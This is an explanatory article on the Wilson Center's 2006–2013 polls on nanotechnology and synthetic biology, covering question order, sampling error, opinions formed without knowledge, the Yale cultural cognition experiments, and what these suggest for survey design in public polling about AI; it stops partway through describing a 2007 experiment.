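# The Wilson Center polls on nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and what they teach about polling on AI

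## What the Wilson Center polls were and how they were run

The Wilson Center polls were six national telephone surveys, conducted between 2006 and 2013, that asked American adults what they had heard and what they thought about nanotechnology and, from 2008, synthetic biology. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, commissioned them from the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates. The polls had to measure opinion on subjects most people had barely heard of, which is an old problem in survey research. People often answer such questions anyway, and a table of results doesn't distinguish their answers from considered opinions.

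Hart Research dealt with this by asking people how much they had heard, recording a first opinion, reading out a short description and then asking again. People who poll on AI have some reason to study how well this worked. Far more people know of AI today than knew of nanotechnology in 2006, but many questions about AI concern things that few respondents have had reason to think about, such as a particular safety rule or a risk from systems that do not yet exist.

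Nanotechnology means making and using materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, where they can behave differently from the same materials in bulk. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005) puts that scale at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Paints, cosmetics and clothing that used such materials, or were marketed as using them, were already on sale.

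Synthetic biology means designing or redesigning organisms, such as bacteria, by writing new genetic code. Its researchers hoped for cheaper medicines and cleaner fuels. The Wilson Center's *Synthetic Biology* (2010), an invitation to the launch of the fifth poll, cites a milestone from that year, the Venter Institute's announcement of a bacterial cell controlled by a synthesized genome.

### The sponsor, the pollster and the six polls

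The Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American charity, set up the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in April 2005. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology*, the Project was meant to help business, governments and the public anticipate and manage the possible effects of nanotechnology on health and the environment. The Project used discussion groups to study public opinion in 2005, and later turned to Hart Research for a national poll. Hart also produced the NBC News/Wall Street Journal polls, and its president, Geoffrey Garin, presented results at the Project's public launches. By 2013 the report named the Synthetic Biology Project, also at the Wilson Center, as the sponsor.

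| Poll | Interviews | Adults | Margin of error | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | August | 1,014 | ±3.1 points | Nanotechnology: awareness, risks and benefits; oversight of drugs and cosmetics |
| 2007 | 27–28 August | 1,014 | ±3.1 points | Nanotechnology: awareness, risks and benefits, use in food and food containers; federal agencies |
| 2008 | 20–25 August | 1,003 | ±3.1 points | Nanotechnology and synthetic biology: awareness, risks and benefits |
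| 2009 | 9–13 September | 1,001 | ±3.1 points | Awareness of nanotechnology; synthetic biology, including biofuels; agencies and regulation |
| 2010 | 16–22 August | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | Awareness of nanotechnology; synthetic biology, including flu vaccine and faster-growing livestock; oversight |
| 2013 | 10–14 January | 804 | ±3.5 points | Awareness of nanotechnology; synthetic biology, including mosquitoes, fertilizer and food additives; oversight; amateur biology |

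Most of these details come from Hart Research's own reports. The Wilson Center's *Poll* gives the dates and sample for 2010, and a summary from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, gives that year's margin of error. The margin for 2006 follows from the sample size. The table also shows that interest shifted from 2009 on, when Hart Research listed only awareness among its nanotechnology subjects and spent most of the interview on synthetic biology.

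The 2013 poll is the only one known to have included people without a landline. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013) counts 243 respondents who used only a mobile phone, and the firm's launch slides of the same title show that the other 561 interviews were by landline. Hart Research did not mention mobile phones in its reports on the 2007, 2008 and 2009 polls, and the announcements of the 2006 and 2010 polls also leave this unclear, so the earlier polls may have reached only landlines. Adults without a landline were younger on average. If Hart Research first added them in 2013, the new mix of respondents could explain part of any change in results since 2010.

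### The order of an interview

The interviews followed much the same order each year. The interviewer first asked how much the respondent had heard about the subject (a lot, some, just a little or nothing at all). For synthetic biology, the interviewer then asked an open question about what the respondent thought it was and what words or images it brought to mind. Next, still without defining the subject, the interviewer got the respondent's initial impression by asking whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, the risks would outweigh the benefits, or the two would be about equal.

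The interviewer next read a statement aloud. The nanotechnology statement in Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) is about 200 words long. It defines nanotechnology, then lists benefits such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and ends with risks such as harm to people who breathe the materials in. The interviewer then repeated the question about risks and benefits, and this second answer is the informed impression.

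Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Synthetic Biology* (2008) repeats the nanotechnology statement word for word and adds one on synthetic biology, which the firm reused unchanged in 2009 and 2013. Keeping the wording the same matters because a new text could by itself change the answers from one year to the next.

At least in 2009, questions about policy came after the statement. In Hart Research Associates' *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009), respondents heard about the risks and benefits of synthetic biology before weighing arguments for and against synthetic biofuels. They were therefore answering just after a very short lesson in the subject that the wider public had not had.

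The order is harder to determine for the questions about trust in agencies and companies. Hart Research opened its 2007 report with them and listed them first among its subjects for 2009, so interviewers may have asked them before anything else. If they came after the statement, its mention of possible harm could have affected the ratings.

### Answers without opinions

Non-attitudes, which are answers from people who had no opinion on the question beforehand, are most likely at the initial impression step. These respondents may be guessing from the sound of a word, drawing on a general liking for science, or trying to be helpful.

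A separate study by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, suggests how common this can be. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies reported that more than 80% of the study's respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet more than 90% gave an opinion on its risks and benefits without being given any more information. At least 70% must therefore have given an opinion despite having heard little or nothing, though some of them may have heard enough to form a real, if weak, opinion.

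The answers a poll offers also affect its results. *Meaning of Ambiguity*, a study of 994 respondents in Japan, asked whether synthetic biology should be developed and offered several alternatives to a plain yes or no. About 30% said they could not judge at this time, 18% said they could not judge on their own, and 31% both agreed and disagreed, leaving 21% with a clear view either way. These percentages can't be applied to the Hart polls, which asked a different question in a different country. But Hart Research had only one category, "not sure", for everyone who did not give a view, so its results do not distinguish people who had never thought about the matter from people who had thought about it and were still undecided.

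A pollster can use a split-sample experiment to test how much answers depend on the wording of a question or the information given with it. The pollster randomly assigns respondents to groups and gives each group different wording or information. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the pollster can attribute the difference to the wording or information, because the assignment was random.

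Pollsters could test the effect of the verb used to describe synthetic biology by varying it at random. *Word selection affects perceptions of synthetic biology* compared reactions to "create" and "construct", and advised scientists to use "construct" if they wanted to avoid a bad impression. The Hart statement on synthetic biology ends with the moral questions raised by the ability to "create artificial life". Hart Research's reports don't mention varying the text at random. If every respondent heard that phrase, there is no way to tell from the polls how much it contributed to the informed impression.

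Hart Research also held small focus groups alongside several of the polls, usually two at a time. In 2006 women discussed nanotechnology in cosmetics, and in 2007 men and women discussed it in food. The 2008 and 2009 groups, both in Baltimore, discussed synthetic biology. Such groups can bring out reasons that fixed-answer questions miss, though they are too small to produce national percentages. Von Bubnoff (2006) reported in *Survey says Americans fear what they don't know* that many of the women in 2006 were surprised at how little the government oversaw cosmetics with nanomaterials. In 2008 a Baltimore woman who had read a list of the risks of synthetic biology complained of "too many might's and too many possibly's". Whoever wrote the list presumably meant those words as caution, but they made her uneasy, which would be useful to know when drafting a balanced statement for a poll.

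### What a change of a few points means

With about a thousand respondents, chance alone moves the results by a few points. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who give a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the share in a random sample typically lies from the share in the whole population. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The result is largest when p is 0.5, and pollsters normally quote that value. For the 1,014 adults of 2006 or 2007, 0.25/1,014 is about 0.000247. Its square root is 0.0157, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or 3.1 points. For a share of 30% the margin is slightly smaller, at 2.8 points.

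Groups within the sample have much wider margins of error. In 2007 only 6% of respondents, about 61 people, had heard a lot about nanotechnology, and the margin for a group that size can exceed 12 points.

A change between two polls carries the sampling error of both. If the samples are independent, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

With both shares near 30% and 1,014 people in each poll, the threshold is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.21/1,014), or 4.0 points. The share who had heard a lot or some about nanotechnology fell from 30% in 2006 to 27% in 2007, a drop that chance could easily explain. For changes between 2010 and 2013, the threshold is about 4.3 points because the 2013 sample was smaller.

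The 4-point rule assumes that each poll surveyed a simple random sample of adults and asked the same question at the same point in the interview. But in real telephone polls, some people never pick up and others refuse, and pollsters usually weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population in characteristics such as age and sex. Weighting tends to widen the true margin of error. If it raised the variance by half, for example, the threshold would be 4.9 points instead of 4.0. Hart Research did not give response rates or a weighting method in its reports for 2007, 2008, 2009 and 2013, so 4 points is better treated as a minimum.

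The rule is also meant for a single comparison chosen in advance. The 2013 report breaks down opinion for more than twenty groups, and with that many comparisons, about one is likely to pass a 95% test by chance.

### What the sponsor wanted from the polls

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies was open about wanting the polls to have an effect. David Rejeski, its director, said in *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*, the press release for the 2006 poll, that the purpose was "to spark discussion about nanotechnology's promise and about potential health and environmental risks". He also called on government and industry to do more to educate the public and study the risks.

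The release came out on 19 September 2006, two days before the House Committee on Science was to hold a hearing on federal research into nanotechnology safety. Andrew Maynard, the Project's chief science adviser, was to be one of the witnesses. The Food and Drug Administration's first major public meeting on products with nanomaterials was three weeks away, and the launch notice, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology* (2006), described the poll as timely because of that meeting. Two years later, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech and Synbio* (2008), Rejeski linked low awareness of synthetic biology to the arrival of a new president.

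None of this is unusual for a policy institute, and releasing the results in September could not have affected answers given in August. A sponsor is more likely to exert influence by choosing the questions and the findings that lead the press release. The Project's interest in oversight probably explains why the polls asked so much about federal agencies and regulation.

The release of the 2006 results swapped two figures through a clerical mistake. According to the release, 35% of the public believed the risks of nanotechnology would outweigh the benefits, and 7% expected them to be about equal. Hart Research Associates acknowledged the error a year later in an endnote. Only 7% had put the risks first, so the figure in circulation at the time of the hearing was five times the correct one.

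von Bubnoff repeated it in the trade publication *Small Times*, together with Garin's comment that people who know less about nanotechnology are more sceptical and fearful. The corrected initial impressions do not bear that out. Among people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology, 4% thought the risks would be greater, 3% thought the benefits would be, and nearly three-quarters gave no opinion. Only after the statement did that group lean towards risk.

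## Asking what people have heard and what they think so far

Hart Research asked about awareness of nanotechnology in all six polls and awareness of synthetic biology in the last four. The figures are percentages of all adults.

| Poll | Nanotechnology: heard a lot or some | Nanotechnology: heard nothing | Synthetic biology: heard a lot or some | Synthetic biology: heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
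| 2006 | 30 | 42 | – | – |
| 2007 | 27 | 42 | – | – |
| 2008 | 24 | 49 | 9 | 67 |
| 2009 | 31 | 37 | 22 | 48 |
| 2010 | 34 | 33 | 26 | 43 |
| 2013 | 31 | 39 | 23 | 45 |

Awareness of nanotechnology ended about where it began. It fell 6 points from 2006 to 2008 and rose 7 points a year later, and both changes exceeded the roughly 3.9 points that sampling error could easily explain. Every other change from one poll to the next was 3 points, which chance could have produced. When Pew Charitable Trusts announced the 2009 results, Andrew Maynard complained that awareness had "barely moved a nanometer" in over four years, despite billions of dollars in research funding and more than 1,000 products on sale.

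Combining "a lot" and "some" hides a small change at the end of the series. Between 2010 and 2013, the share who had heard a lot fell from 13% to 9%, and the share who had heard nothing rose from 33% to 39%. Both changes pass the minimum threshold, but changes like these can also turn up by chance when someone makes many comparisons. Hart Research Associates fairly described awareness over those years as largely steady.

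Awareness varied far more with education than over time. In 2013, 46% of college graduates had heard a lot or some about nanotechnology, against 13% of people with a high school education or less. People who knew of one technology also tended to know of the other: 46% of those who had heard of nanotechnology had heard of synthetic biology, twice the national figure. These people may have followed science news, but some may have said yes to any technical term, and the polls had no question that would have detected this.

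Awareness of synthetic biology rose from 9% to 22% between 2008 and 2009, far more than the 3.1 points that sampling error could explain. The cause is less certain. Awareness of nanotechnology rose in the same year, so the cause may not have been news about synthetic biology. The 2009 sample may have included more people who followed science, or the shorter set of nanotechnology questions that year may have affected how people answered the questions that followed.

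In May 2010 the Venter Institute announced its bacterial cell with a synthesized genome, and the news was widely covered. When Hart Research interviewed people that August, awareness of synthetic biology had risen 4 points from the previous year. That was just over the threshold of 3.7, and rounding or weighting could easily account for the excess. By 2013 awareness had slipped back to 23%. Yet 24% of the 2010 respondents recalled hearing about the breakthrough itself, according to *What do people think about synthetic biology?* (Maynard 2010), written after Maynard had left the Project. Some people may have remembered a story about a man-made cell without connecting it to the words "synthetic biology". An awareness question measures whether people recognize a name, so it can miss those who know of the subject by another name or by none.

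### What it means to have "heard of" something

Maynard warned against relying much on the awareness figures without benchmark questions, which ask about other topics to show what counts as a high or low figure. As a rough benchmark, he offered a 2009 Pew poll taken just after Susan Boyle became famous. It asked 1,005 people to name the woman whose singing had surprised audiences on *Britain's Got Talent*, and about 66% could. In 2010, 67% of Hart's respondents had heard at least a little about nanotechnology, which looks respectable by comparison. Maynard conceded that the comparison would not stand up to much scrutiny. One problem is that Pew's respondents had to produce a name, while Hart's only had to say that they recognized one.

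Answers to the same awareness question can also vary quite a bit between surveys. The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey by NORC at the University of Chicago, asked it in 2006 with the same four answer choices as Hart Research. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Familiarity with nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2008) reports that 20% of the 1,864 adults surveyed had heard a lot or some and 54% had heard nothing. Hart's figures for that year were 30% and 42%. The 10-point gap in the share who had heard a lot or some is as wide as the range in Hart's whole series.

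That matters for the headline on the Project's 2006 press release, which announced that awareness was growing. von Bubnoff reported that the headline was based on a comparison of 30% in 2006 with 16% in 2004. The Hart series began in 2006, so the 2004 figure came from another survey. If the Project had compared that 16% with the General Social Survey's 20% instead of Hart's 30%, the increase would have been 4 points rather than 14. Hart's next two polls found awareness falling.

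Few surveys tested what people knew. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010), a review of the field, notes that most relied on respondents' own reports of their awareness. It also mistakenly says that 24% to 31% of Hart's respondents had heard "a lot" between 2006 and 2009. That was the share who had heard a lot or some, and the share who had heard a lot was never above 10%.

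In 2006 the General Social Survey tested the 822 respondents who had heard of nanotechnology by reading them two true statements about it. *Correct answers to polar and nanotechnology questions, by respondent characteristic* reports that 57% correctly accepted that nanotechnology involves manipulating extremely small units of matter, such as atoms, to produce better materials. Only 39% accepted that materials at this scale often have different properties than they do at larger scales, which is the main reason people worry about their safety.

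If people who had never heard of nanotechnology knew neither fact, about a quarter of all adults knew the first and fewer than a fifth knew the second. Even these estimates may be too high, because both statements were true and a respondent who agreed with everything would have gotten both right.

### First opinions

The initial impressions below, which Hart's interviewers recorded before explaining the technology, are again percentages of all adults.

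| Poll | Subject | Benefits greater | Risks greater | About equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nanotechnology | 15 | 7 | 35 | 43 |
| 2007 | Nanotechnology | 18 | 6 | 25 | 51 |
| 2008 | Nanotechnology | 20 | 7 | 25 | 48 |
| 2008 | Synthetic biology | 21 | 16 | 29 | 34 |
| 2009 | Synthetic biology | 18 | 19 | 32 | 31 |
| 2013 | Synthetic biology | 18 | 15 | 40 | 27 |

People who took a side on nanotechnology mostly favoured it, and support was highest among those who had heard the most. In 2008, 49% of those who had heard a lot thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 8% of those who had heard nothing. Only 5% of those who had heard nothing thought the risks would be greater, and 65% gave no opinion.

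Hart's results were typical of their time. In a 2009 review, Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined the available surveys of nanotechnology and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected more risk than benefit by 3 to 1. According to Besley's summary of the review, about half of respondents were unfamiliar with nanotechnology, and 44% had no opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. Satterfield called this reluctance to answer unusual.

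In the Yale group's survey, however, more than nine in ten of the 1,800 people questioned online gave an opinion. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, the psychologist Paul Slovic said gut feeling influenced their answers more than any other factor. The share of people giving an opinion can range from about half to nine-tenths, so it probably depends a good deal on how the survey is done.

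"About equal" is the hardest answer to interpret, because it might come from someone who has weighed the two sides or from someone who would rather not admit to having no idea. For nanotechnology, the share choosing it fell by 10 points between 2006 and 2007, while "not sure" rose by 8. For synthetic biology, "about equal" rose by 11 points between 2008 and 2013, while "not sure" fell by 7. The polls did not follow individuals, so these may not be the same people changing their answers. Still, we would expect this pattern if many people with no opinion treated the two answers as interchangeable.

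### An opinion formed from a name

The 2008 poll asked about both technologies in full. Synthetic biology was much less familiar than nanotechnology, yet people were more willing to judge it. Only 34% gave no view on synthetic biology, compared with 48% on nanotechnology. The gap was wider among people who had heard nothing about the technology they were asked to judge, with 40% giving no view on synthetic biology and 65% on nanotechnology.

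This is probably because "synthetic biology" consists of two words people already know. Hart Research Associates asked respondents what they thought it was, regardless of how much they had heard about it, and 71% gave an answer. The most common answer, from 28%, was something man-made, artificial, fake or unnatural. Another 11% mentioned cloning or genetic engineering. One woman in the Baltimore focus groups answered, "Robots." A participant the following year thought of fake pearls and diamonds.

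Some respondents were judging something other than synthetic biology. In 2013, 10% associated the term with prosthetics or artificial organs and limbs, and 9% with synthetic oils and materials. The poll counted their views on the risks and benefits of synthetic biology with everyone else's.

Practice at answering this sort of question can't be the main cause. Respondents would have had some practice in 2008 if interviewers asked about nanotechnology before synthetic biology. But in 2009 Hart Research Associates asked people only about their awareness of nanotechnology, not their views on it, and the share with no view on synthetic biology was still just 31%. The explanation from the name is more plausible, but it is untested because Hart Research did not ask what the word "nanotechnology" brought to mind.

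Survey researchers had already studied people's habit of giving opinions on subjects they know nothing about. Around 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, and separately George Bishop and colleagues, asked people about issues that were extremely obscure or did not exist. Some people answered anyway, because they mistook the issue for a real one, worked out a meaning from the words, or wanted to hide their ignorance of what they took to be a real subject. A significant minority did the same in a later study, *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010).

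Less educated people are more likely to give no answer to ordinary survey questions. In the early experiments with invented issues, however, better educated people declined more often, presumably because they were more confident that they would have heard of a real issue. Hart's nanotechnology results follow the ordinary pattern, with about 56% of people with a high school education or less giving no view in 2007, compared with 43% of college graduates. This suggests that at least some of the opinions were based on real familiarity with the subject.

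### Two surveys, one year, different answers

The General Social Survey also asked about the benefits and harms of nanotechnology in 2006, and its results look very different from the Wilson Center's. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018) gives the figures for four years.

| General Social Survey | Benefits greater | Harms greater | About equal | Don't know |
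|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40 | 9 | 19 | 32 |
| 2008 | 39 | 9 | 13 | 40 |
| 2010 | 37 | 11 | 9 | 43 |
| 2016 | 50 | 18 | 10 | 21 |

In 2006, 40% of respondents in one survey expected nanotechnology to bring more benefit than harm, compared with 15% in the Hart poll. Fewer people in the survey with the 40% figure had heard of nanotechnology, so being better informed doesn't explain the gap. At least three differences between the surveys could have contributed to it.

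First, the General Social Survey defined nanotechnology, while Hart gave respondents only the word. The survey's question began with a statement that nanotechnology works "atom by atom to build new structures, materials, and machines" and that new technologies have often brought both benefits and harmful results. A definition gives people something to judge, which should reduce the number of "don't know" answers. This one also described nanotechnology as a way of building things.

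The surveys also offered different answers. Hart Research included "about equal" among the choices. The National Science Board's *Science and Technology* (2018) explains that in the General Social Survey, people had to volunteer that answer or insist that they didn't know. Leaving out a middle option pushes some people towards one side or the other. But if those people had divided in the same way as everyone else, the ratio in the General Social Survey would have been close to Hart's 2 to 1 in favour of benefits, and it was more than 4 to 1.

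Finally, Hart Research interviewed people by telephone, while the National Science Board's *U.S. Survey Data Sources* (2018) lists the General Social Survey as mainly face-to-face. The two methods reach somewhat different people, and respondents may be more or less willing to admit ignorance in person than over the phone.

All three differences were present at once, so the results can't show how much each one mattered. A pollster could separate the effects of the first two with a split-sample experiment that used four random groups: one with both the definition and the middle option, one with only the definition, one with only the middle option, and one with neither. Testing the interview method as well would double the number of groups to eight.

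The surveys agreed better on the direction of change. The share of people who were undecided rose between 2006 and 2008 in both, by 5 points in Hart's polls and 8 in the General Social Survey. Repeating a question in the same words can show a trend even when the share giving each answer depends heavily on the wording.

Even then, the trend depends on whether people without an opinion are counted. In the General Social Survey, the share expecting more benefit rose from 37% in 2010 to 50% in 2016, but the share who didn't know fell by half over the same period. Among people with an opinion, 65% expected more benefit in 2010 and 64% in 2016, while the share expecting more harm had climbed from 13% in 2006 to 23%. The National Science Board cautioned that, because people knew so little about the subject, many may have been expressing their general trust in science or their view of the world.

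### How the 2006 mistake became a story about fear

The General Social Survey's 9% would have been a useful check on the Project's 2006 press release, which swapped two figures and reported 35% for more risk and 7% for "about equal". The swap may also explain Geoffrey Garin's remark that people who knew less were more fearful. In the corrected table from Hart Research Associates, 20% of the people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology expected a balance. If the same swap affected the figures for each group, Garin would have seen 20% of the least informed expecting more risk and only 3% expecting more benefit, and his remark would have been a reasonable reading of the faulty table.

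Hart Research posted a revised report, but two archived copies of the press release, one kept by the Wilson Center and one by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, still give the incorrect figure of 35%. The *Small Times* article also still wrongly reports that more people see risks than benefits.

### The same steps in a poll on AI

None of these surveys asked about AI, so any lessons for AI polls are inferences. Pollsters will learn little from asking whether people have heard of AI once nearly everyone says yes. The four-point awareness scale is more useful for narrower subjects, such as a particular law or "superintelligence", meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities.

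When asking whether people have heard of an AI law, a pollster could also ask about an invented one as a benchmark, and tell respondents afterwards that it was invented. If 30% claimed to have heard of the real law and 12% claimed to have heard of the invented one, the 30% would seem much less reliable as a measure of awareness. A few true-or-false questions would also help, provided some of the statements were false.

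"Superintelligence" may present the same difficulty as "synthetic biology". Both parts are familiar, so people who have never heard the word can still guess a meaning and react to that. If so, a low share of "not sure" answers would be poor evidence that the public had thought about the subject. To test this, a pollster could give a random half of the sample the word alone and the other half a plain description of such a system, then compare the opinions and how many people in each half declined to give one. Asking beforehand what the word brings to mind would show how many respondents were picturing a chatbot, a robot or something from a film.

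## Giving people information and asking again

Hart Research used the informed impression, the answer people gave after hearing its statement, to estimate what they might think once they knew more. But respondents had learned only what the firm chose to put in the statement.

The nanotechnology statement gave more examples of benefits than of risks. It named five kinds of product, including food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers and better sunscreens. It then listed four broader hopes: treating disease, cleaning up the environment, strengthening national security and providing cheaper energy. The part on risks began with a caveat that research was not yet conclusive. It then listed two concerns: nanomaterials might harm the environment or people who breathed them in, and invisible monitoring devices could threaten privacy and national security.

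The synthetic biology statement was more balanced. It listed benefits such as treatments for cancer and other diseases, cheaper medicines, cleaner fuels and organisms that break down pollution. None of these was a product people could already buy. The concerns it listed were man-made organisms that behave unpredictably, damage to the environment, use as weapons and the morality of creating life.

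Hart Research printed the benefits first each time and did not mention reversing the order. A chart in its 2013 report labels the paragraph on risks "Statement B". Pollsters sometimes use such labels when they rotate the order of statements, but this is only weak evidence of rotation. If the risks always came last, they may have been fresher in people's minds when the interviewer repeated the question.

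The table shows the percentages of all adults giving each answer before and after the statement.

| Poll | Subject | Benefits greater | Risks greater | About equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nanotechnology | 15 → 26 | 7 → 18 | 35 → 49 | 43 → 7 |
| 2007 | Nanotechnology | 18 → 30 | 6 → 22 | 25 → 37 | 51 → 11 |
| 2008 | Nanotechnology | 20 → 30 | 7 → 23 | 25 → 38 | 48 → 9 |
| 2008 | Synthetic biology | 21 → 28 | 16 → 35 | 29 → 29 | 34 → 8 |
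| 2009 | Synthetic biology | 18 → 25 | 19 → 35 | 32 → 34 | 31 → 6 |
| 2013 | Synthetic biology | 18 → 24 | 15 → 33 | 40 → 38 | 27 → 5 |

Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. In 2007 "not sure" fell by 40 points, while risks gained 16, benefits 12 and "about equal" 12. These are net figures, so some people may also have switched between the other answers.

Among those who took a side on nanotechnology that year, the share favouring benefits fell from 75% to 58% after the statement. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because the people who had just formed an opinion leaned towards risk and outnumbered those who already had one. The fall therefore doesn't show that the statement turned people against nanotechnology.

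For synthetic biology, opinion shifted from favouring benefits to favouring risks. In 2008, 57% of those who took a side favoured benefits before the statement and 44% did so afterwards. The share of all adults who put the risks first rose by 16 to 19 points in each of the three synthetic biology polls, much as it did for nanotechnology in 2007 and 2008. The share who put the benefits first rose by only 6 or 7 points, compared with 10 to 12 for nanotechnology. This may be because people found synthetic biology less appealing or because the nanotechnology statement listed more benefits, and more familiar ones, but the polls can't separate the two explanations.

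In 2007, the people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology changed their answers the most. The share of them who thought the risks would be greater rose from 4% to 31%, and the share who thought the benefits would be greater rose from 3% to 17%. Among those who had heard a lot, the share who thought the risks would be greater stayed at 8%. That share rose more among women (from 7% to 29%) than among men (from 5% to 15%), and Hart Research Associates noted that more than half of the women had heard nothing about nanotechnology.

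Religion seems to have affected how people reacted to the information about synthetic biology. In 2013 the share putting risks first rose by 27 points among evangelicals and by 22 points among people who attended services weekly, but by only 12 points among those who rarely or never attended. The sentence about creating artificial life may partly explain the difference.

An opinion about a whole technology can also be a poor guide to opinions about its uses. In the 2009 poll by Hart Research Associates, only 25% of respondents thought the benefits of synthetic biology would outweigh the risks after hearing the statement. But when interviewers read them arguments for and against synthetic biofuels, 52% wanted to encourage their development and 38% wanted to discourage it. Among people who had said the risks and benefits would be about equal, 65% wanted to encourage it.

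### The familiarity hypothesis

In every poll for which Hart Research's figures are available, people who had heard more about a technology viewed it more favourably. In its 2006 press release, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies took this pattern as support for experts who wanted more public information and discussion. Others went further and expected support to grow as awareness spread, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the familiarity hypothesis.

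Responses to Hart's second question already gave some reason to doubt the hypothesis, since people who had heard nothing about the technology leaned towards seeing it as risky once they were told something. The Wilson Center, which sponsored the polls, cautioned in its 2013 *Awareness and Impressions of Synthetic Biology* that feelings about the science "do not necessarily become more positive as respondents learn more". A defender of the hypothesis could reply that people don't normally learn about a technology by hearing a pollster list its dangers over the phone. They might instead use a product and find that it works.

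The bigger problem is that the polls don't show what caused the pattern. People who already like new technology may be the ones who read about it, or a third factor, such as education or general attitude to risk, may lead people both to learn about nanotechnology and to approve of it. In either case, informing everyone else would not necessarily make them more favourable.

In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) found that, among people given only a definition of nanotechnology, 81% of those already familiar with it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power, the internet and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology probably didn't reduce those other worries, so it may not explain the group's more favorable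 view of nanotechnology either.

### Testing the hypothesis with separate groups

Dan Kahan and his colleagues in Yale's Cultural Cognition Project thought the third factor was probably cultural. "Cultural cognition" was their term for people's tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit their values. They measured those values on two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism, which favours free markets and personal responsibility, to communitarianism, which favours collective obligations. They expected people with individualist or hierarchical values to play down the risks of technology, because taking them seriously could justify restrictions on business or challenge people in authority. They expected egalitarians and communitarians, who are more suspicious of commerce, to take the risks more seriously.

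The researchers tested this in December 2006 on an online sample of 1,862 adults, with funding from the Project, the National Science Foundation and a fund at Yale. About 1,500 people read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. About 350 also read two sets of paragraphs in random order, one on benefits and one on risks, adapted from Hart's 2006 statement. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, and whether the difference would be slight or great.

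Kahan and his colleagues objected to Hart's method of asking the same person twice, because a respondent who has just been given information may change an answer to seem open-minded, without having been persuaded. With two separate groups, each person answers only once and has no earlier answer to revise. The objection is reasonable, though a wish to seem open-minded doesn't explain why more of Hart's respondents moved to risk than to benefit.

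The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 4. Higher numbers mean a more favourable view, and 2.5 is the midpoint.

| Group | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

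The extra information made no difference to the overall average, or to the average among people who had known little about nanotechnology. That counts against the familiarity hypothesis, at least for information of this kind and length. But the cultural groups' views diverged in the directions the researchers had predicted.

Kahan and colleagues considered this strong confirmation of their theory, but the shifts were small. Individualists went from 0.08 points below communitarians to 0.19 points above them. That change was significant at the 5% level, but the change in the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level. Both tests were one-sided, which makes them easier to pass when the result is in the predicted direction.

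The cultural groups' averages in the table moved apart, but all stayed on the favourable side of the midpoint. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology*, the press summary, reported more starkly that people with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to see the risks as outweighing the benefits. It announced the later journal version, which may have analysed the data differently.

The results also don't fit neatly with the idea that individualism explains why people familiar with nanotechnology were more favourable to it. Individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, but among people who read only the definition, they were no more favourable than communitarians. Sex is a better candidate for a third factor, since men were both more familiar with nanotechnology than women and more favourable to it (2.81 against 2.50).

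### Why Hart's respondents moved and Kahan's did not

Hart's respondents moved towards risk on balance, while the average among Kahan's did not change. The difference may come more from the questions than from the information. In 2006, only 22% of Hart's respondents took a side at first. Kahan's comparison group, like people in the General Social Survey, was given a definition and no middle option, and 89% took a side.

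Among people in Kahan's comparison group who took a side, about 60% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In Hart's 2006 poll, the equivalent share was 68% before respondents heard the statement and 59% after. Kahan's group had read only a definition before having to choose, yet their result was almost the same as Hart's after the whole statement. This suggests that much of the shift in Hart's polls came from hesitant people giving an answer for the first time, and that the particular benefits and risks mattered less. This is an inference from two different surveys, one conducted by telephone and the other online. Hart Research could have tested it by reading only the definition to a random half of its sample.

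### Who makes the argument

The researchers ran a second experiment on about 1,600 adults between June and August 2007, described in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2008). Half of the first 800 read only a short definition of nanotechnology, while the other half also read two opposing arguments. One was for suspending the development of nanotechnology until scientists knew more about its risks, and the other was for continuing in the meantime. The researchers combined the answers to seven questions into a six-point scale of concern.

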